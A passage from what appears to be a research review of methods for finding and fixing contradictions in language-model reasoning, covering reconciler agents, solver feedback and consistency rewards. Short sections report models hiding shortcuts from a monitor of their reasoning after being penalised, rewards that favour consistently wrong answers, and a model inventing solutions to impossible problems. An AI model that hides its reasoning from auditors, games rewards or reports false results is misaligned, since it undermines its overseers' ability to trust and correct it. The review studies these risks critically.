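A model that flags all three versions has found every real contradiction but is useless as a detector. The researcher should therefore separately score conflicts found, conflicts resolved or properly reported, false flags and final answers. The test should also include traces like the original ferry example, where the error is in the model's own steps, because Tsui's results show that models treat their own errors differently.

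The comparison also has to allow for cost. If the instruction makes a model write twice as much, another group of runs should spend the same number of tokens on a neutral request to think again, and a third group on independent answers followed by a vote. For review or debate, the strongest participant working alone should be among the comparisons. The existing studies meet these conditions only in part:

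| Study | What it scored | Cases with nothing to correct | Comparison at similar cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Final accuracy | Yes | For debate only |
| Mündler and colleagues | Contradictions found and removed | Yes | No |
| Tsui | Final accuracy | No | No |
| Sadowski and Chudziak | Contradictions found, and final answers | Yes | Yes, with repeated solving |
| Zhang and Shrestha | Final accuracy | Yes | Yes |
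| Bertalanič and Fortuna | Final accuracy | Yes | No |

The number of consistent texts also matters. If a check raises no false flags on 100 of them, its actual false-alarm rate could still be about 3 per cent. At that rate, most of its flags would be wrong if only one text in a hundred contained a contradiction.

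## Do separate checking tools and training for consistency help?

Separate checks help most when they give a model information it lacked, such as a new source or the exact claims that conflict. Telling it only that something is wrong achieves little. Training can make a model's reasoning traces agree with its answers more often, but the rewards researchers have tried do not depend on whether the steps contradict each other. Some of the most impressive results come from small tests in which every case contained a conflict.

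### Memory that records conflicts

An aggregator usually settles a conflict by writing one answer, and the rejected claim disappears. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LatticeMind*, propose a shared memory in which each claim has a status: proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. For the coach in the school trip, it would work roughly like this:

1. One agent records a price of £310 from this year's quote, and another records £280 from last year's invoice. Both entries start as "proposed".
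2. A program with fixed rules, the checker, flags the clash without calling a language model.
3. If the rules cannot settle it, a model called the reconciler compares the evidence. Here it confirms £310 and marks £280 as superseded.
4. The agent that writes the answer uses the confirmed price. The memory keeps the rejected price and its source, so a later agent does not have to settle the matter again.

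The team tested this on 75 questions from ConflictBank, a collection in which sources disagree about the answer. Three agents running the model Qwen3-Max each read one source, and the team hid any labels that showed which source to trust.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| LatticeMind | 97% |
| One agent reads all three sources | 63% |
| Majority vote | 61% |
| A judge model chooses an answer | 60% |
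| Debate | 45% |
| Merging without reconciliation | 32% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance, but conflict handling may explain only part of them. In a separate run on 50 questions, the full system scored 96 per cent, compared with 82 per cent without the reconciler and 84 per cent without the checker, although the drop without the checker could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Only the checker calls the reconciler, so the system without the checker had neither, yet it still scored about 20 points more than the best alternative in the table. This comparison is rough because the two runs used different numbers of questions, but something other than conflict handling must account for much of the advantage. It may be the way the memory presents claims and evidence to the agent that answers, which the experiment did not isolate.

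The planted conflicts also made the checker's task easy. In the 50-question run, it reported three conflicts per question, one for each pair of agents, so the test cannot show how often the checker would raise false alarms when agents agree. The sources always appeared in the same order, which could help a method that favours one position. The reconciler relied on clues in the text, such as citations and dates, so a false claim with a convincing citation might be chosen over a true one. If all the sources were wrong, the memory would confirm an error.

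Results on software projects are mixed. In invented project histories full of outdated notes, a version of the memory answered 83 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 70 per cent for the best running summary. But when Zhou and colleagues replayed changes from a real software project, the memory scored 51 per cent and a one-pass summary scored 61 per cent. They also trained a smaller model to carry out the memory's steps. On the test cases, it compared claims and updated their status perfectly. It scored only 0.30 out of 1 at extracting claims from notes, however, and the memory cannot compare claims that were never extracted.

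### An agent that reconciles the others

A simpler remedy is to add one agent whose only job is to reconcile the others' work. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a report about the failure of a company's business software. Four GPT-5 agents in turn identified the cause, ranked its severity, planned the repair and wrote the report, each seeing the work of those before it. A fifth agent then received the incident description and all four outputs, looked for contradictions and wrote a final report.

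GPT-5 also judged whether each report was better than one it had written in a single call. Without the reconciler, the reports were better in 80 of 100 runs, no different in 19 and worse in one. With the reconciler, they were better in all ten runs. This is weak evidence for the reconciler, because even at a rate of 80 per cent, ten better reports in a row would occur about 11 per cent of the time. Every run used the same incident, and nobody counted the contradictions before or after reconciliation. A different remedy, in which a model listed three flaws in its own draft and revised it, also scored ten out of ten on another task.

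The experiment also does not show whether the reconciler corrects errors that all the agents share. Freeman and colleagues added it because a wrong diagnosis by the first agent can lead the others to plan the wrong repair. But if the later agents all accept the diagnosis, their outputs will not contradict one another. The reconciler might still catch the error by comparing the diagnosis with the six symptoms in the incident description. A direct test would insert a wrong diagnosis into the first agent's output and measure how often the final report corrects it.

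A reconciler that can look for new evidence depends less on what the other agents wrote. *NightFeats @ MMU-RAGent NeurIPS 2025* (Fever and Aslam, 2026) describes a system that answers questions from web sources. One of its agents extracts facts with their citations and sorts contradictions into three levels of severity. It settles minor ones by weighing the facts it already has, while more serious ones trigger a new search, at most twice. The system won a competition award based on users' preferences between pairs of answers. However, Fever and Aslam did not test it without reconciliation, so the award doesn't show that this step helped. They also report that the repeated rounds and calls to outside services bring the response time to 10 to 15 seconds per question.

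### Returning the conflict for repair

A solver can identify a conflict more precisely than a reconciling agent, and precise feedback makes a large difference. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tested this by asking a model what a machine must do under a set of software requirements. The solver Z3 checked each answer against a formal version of the requirements. When Z3 rejected an answer, the model could try again up to five times.

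| Feedback after a rejected answer | Correct at first | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 55.4% |
| A general message that the answer was rejected | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| The requirements that the answer violated | 46.2% | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 46.2% | 98.5% |

A counterexample here is a concrete situation in which the answer would break a requirement. The four conditions differed only in their feedback, so the result is good evidence that models can repair an answer when told exactly what is wrong with it. But the solver that gave the feedback also scored the answers, and a model stopped once the solver accepted its answer. Models therefore had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one, unlike in the self-correction experiments described earlier. If the formal requirements misstated the original text, the same process would lead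 models to a wrong answer.

Precise feedback is less useful when the model could have solved the problem without a solver. In *From Errors to Proofs*, Sarkar (2026) had models translate 77 problems, such as seating plans and staff rosters, into formal constraints. If the constraints conflicted, a program removed them one at a time to find a set in which every constraint was needed for the contradiction.

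In a roster for six workers over five days, the set contained seven constraints: the staffing requirement for the last day and a shift limit for each of the six workers. The model found that it had made the staffing requirement stricter than it was in the original text, relaxed it and obtained a valid roster.

This feedback raised the accuracy of the model gemma4:31b from 84.4 to 89.6 per cent. A bare error message raised it to 88.3 per cent, a difference of one problem. The same model solved 98.7 per cent of the problems by writing out its reasoning without a solver.

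The feedback mattered more for a weaker model faced with problems that had no solution. After a bare error message, the model often kept editing its constraints until it could return a solution, and it invented solutions to 11 of the 14 impossible problems in the test. With the conflicting set, it did so for only 1. Sarkar attributes this improvement to the conflicting set, but the prompt that contained it also included an instruction to leave the constraints unchanged if they matched the text and the problem was impossible. The bare error message did not include that instruction, which may therefore explain part of the improvement.

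### More consistent, but how much more accurate?

A solver can also check whether a model's answers to related questions contradict each other. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) gave models a set of facts and about five questions, each asking whether the facts proved a statement, disproved it or left it unknown.

In an example about room bookings, a model says that two meetings can overlap and later says that every overlap respects the room's capacity. The facts allow one of these answers but not both. The solver finds the answers that conflict and returns them to the model, which may revise its latest answer or withdraw an earlier one. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1:

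| Method | Correct answers | Question sets with no contradiction | Time, relative to direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Written reasoning | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority vote of 20 attempts per question | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Majority voting gave the most correct answers but left contradictions in more than a third of the sets, because each vote concerned only one question. In all five models the team tested with every method, repair was one percentage point more accurate than written reasoning and one point less accurate than voting, so its main benefit was consistency.

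Much of that consistency follows from the design. If two repairs fail, the system changes the answer to "unknown", which makes no claim and so cannot contradict anything. A model could therefore be perfectly consistent by answering "unknown" to every question, but it would be useless. Salla and colleagues say that "unknown" answers do not explain their results, because the share of such answers hardly changed.

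Their figures for the solver check alone are hard to reconcile with that statement. In a second set of runs, the check raised the share of consistent sets for DeepSeek-R1 from 62 to 92 per cent. It must have changed at least one answer in each of the additional 30 per cent of sets. Each set has five questions, so that is about 6 per cent of all answers. Since the check replaces conflicting answers with "unknown", the share of "unknown" answers should have risen by about six points. The reported rise is one point, from 18 to 19 per cent.

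Telling the model which answers conflicted helped only a little here. Averaged over the five models, a retry without this information made 88 per cent of sets consistent, and a retry with it made 91 per cent consistent.

Feng and colleagues also used the VeriCoT system described earlier to return failed steps within a single reasoning trace to the model. The share of traces that passed the audit rose by an average of 46 per cent in relative terms, so a pass rate of 25 per cent would rise to about 37. The share that both passed and reached the right answer rose by 41 per cent. Neither figure measures how many wrong answers the feedback corrected, because a model can add a missing premise to a trace whose answer was already right. Most of the original failures were unsupported steps, so the gain is also weak evidence about whether feedback reduces contradictions.

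### Rewarding consistency in training

Training could make these repairs less necessary. The standard reward for correct answers does not penalize a model when its trace contradicts a right answer. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) added a bonus for traces that support the answer and tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using a task in which the model chose the next action in videos of everyday activities. After ordinary training, the model might reason that the person should move a golf ball to the tee, but then answer "hit ball with club".

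The bonus works as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to the same question.
2. A program sets aside the responses with wrong answers.
3. For each correct response, a slowly updated copy of the model reads the question and the trace. The program records how likely the copy is to give the same answer.
4. Responses whose likelihood is at least about average for the group receive an extra reward of 0.5, on top of the reward for a correct answer.

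The team also removed a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its original version during training. GPT-4.1 judged whether each trace supported its answer.

| Training | Accuracy on the hardest questions | Traces that supported the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| The same, without the standard penalty | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Without the penalty, with the GRPO-CARE bonus | 53.4% | 82.4% |
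| Without the penalty, with a different bonus | 49.4% | 86.4% |

The bonus helped, but removing the penalty accounts for about half of the total gain in consistency and more than two thirds of the gain in accuracy. The last row shows that greater consistency does not always bring greater accuracy. In that version, the copy wrote a new answer from each trace, and the bonus depended on whether this answer was correct. Chen and colleagues suggest that randomness in the new answers made training unstable.

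A reward for consistency can also encourage a model to be consistently wrong. In the ferry problem, the train arrives at 10:45 and the traveller catches the ferry. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and the bonus is 0.5:

| Trace | Answer | Bonus for any consistent response | Bonus only if the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival at 10:45, in time | Catches the ferry | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Arrival at 10:55, too late | Catches the ferry | 1 | 1 |
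| Arrival at 10:55, too late | Misses the ferry | 0.5 | 0 |
| Arrival at 10:45, in time | Misses the ferry | 0 | 0 |

If every consistent response earns a bonus, the third response is rewarded even though its arrival time and answer are both wrong. A bonus of 0.5 can have a larger effect than its size implies, because the training algorithm compares responses within a group. If all eight responses in a group are wrong but four are consistent, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.25. The consistent wrong responses then score +1, the same as the correct responses in the earlier example.

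Researchers have rewarded consistency in different ways. *OS-Oracle* (2025), which trains models to judge actions on a computer screen, rewards reasoning that matches the verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) rewards agreement between answers to logically equivalent questions and uses an adjustable weight to balance this against accuracy.

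Like GRPO-CARE, other methods give the full bonus only for correct answers. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) shuffles the answer options and checks whether the reasoning trace still leads to the same correct answer. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives correct responses a bonus for agreeing with other responses in their group.

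Restricting the bonus avoids rewarding errors, but it doesn't directly train the model to make its wrong answers follow from its traces. This matters because most of the inconsistent responses from the image model that Jia and colleagues trained had wrong answers. A wrong answer is also easier for an auditor to diagnose when it follows from its trace.

Both kinds of bonus miss contradictions between steps. For example, a check that compares the trace with the answer could pass the original ferry trace even though it gives two arrival times. Training on audited traces addresses the problem more directly. Feng and colleagues trained a model on traces that had passed their solver-based audit and on comparisons between traces that passed and failed. The model's pass rate rose by a relative 18 per cent, and it was at least as accurate as before on the biomedical and legal questions. Again, the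 higher pass rate need not mean fewer contradictions.

### Rewarding progress towards the answer

*Know When to Stop* describes a training method that looks for places where a trace commits to an answer and compares each answer with the correct one. It does not measure consistency. Suppose a model correctly writes that the traveller catches the ferry, then reconsiders and concludes that she misses it. The algorithm gives a small positive score to the text before the first answer and a negative score to the text that leads from it to the second, with the penalty growing towards the end. An ordinary reward would penalise the whole trace equally.

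This method raised average accuracy from 58.1 to 59.4 per cent on four sets of competition mathematics problems. Phrases that signal a change of approach, such as "let me try another way", fell by 41 per cent, but phrases that signal a contradiction, such as "which is impossible", rose by 13 per cent. The researchers interpret the rise as a sign that the model was detecting and resolving more of its errors.

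That is plausible, since a model has to mention a contradiction to resolve it openly, and a phrase count measures such mentions. The count would miss the ferry trace, where nothing marks the conflict, and would include ordinary proofs that rule out an impossible case. On one of the four sets, AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 50.3 to 47.5 per cent even though the phrases became more common.

### Penalising what a model writes

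If these phrase counts were used to penalise a model whenever its trace mentions a contradiction, the model could learn to stop writing "that can't be right" instead of learning to reason more consistently. An auditor would then see fewer contradictions even if the model neglected just as many.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a similar problem with a different behaviour, taking shortcuts. One training run accidentally exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

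The case is only an analogy, because it concerns shortcuts and not contradictions. Two conflicting arrival times are visible if both are in the trace, but a model could leave one out, just as it can leave out a shortcut, or write so vaguely that no two claims conflict. The trace would then pass a consistency check, but an auditor would learn less from it.

The risk probably depends on what the penalty targets. A penalty for words such as "contradiction" would discourage a model from stating the conflicts it notices. A penalty only for unresolved contradictions would not discourage a model from openly correcting itself, but it would rely on a judge to tell the two apart, and the judge's verdicts can change greatly with the wording of its prompt. Rewarding the final answer for reporting a conflict would put no direct pressure on the reasoning trace.

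A developer could test whether training had removed the neglect or only the signs of it by planting conflicts in the model's input, as Sadowski and Chudziak did with tax cases. The developer would then count how often the final answer ignores these conflicts.
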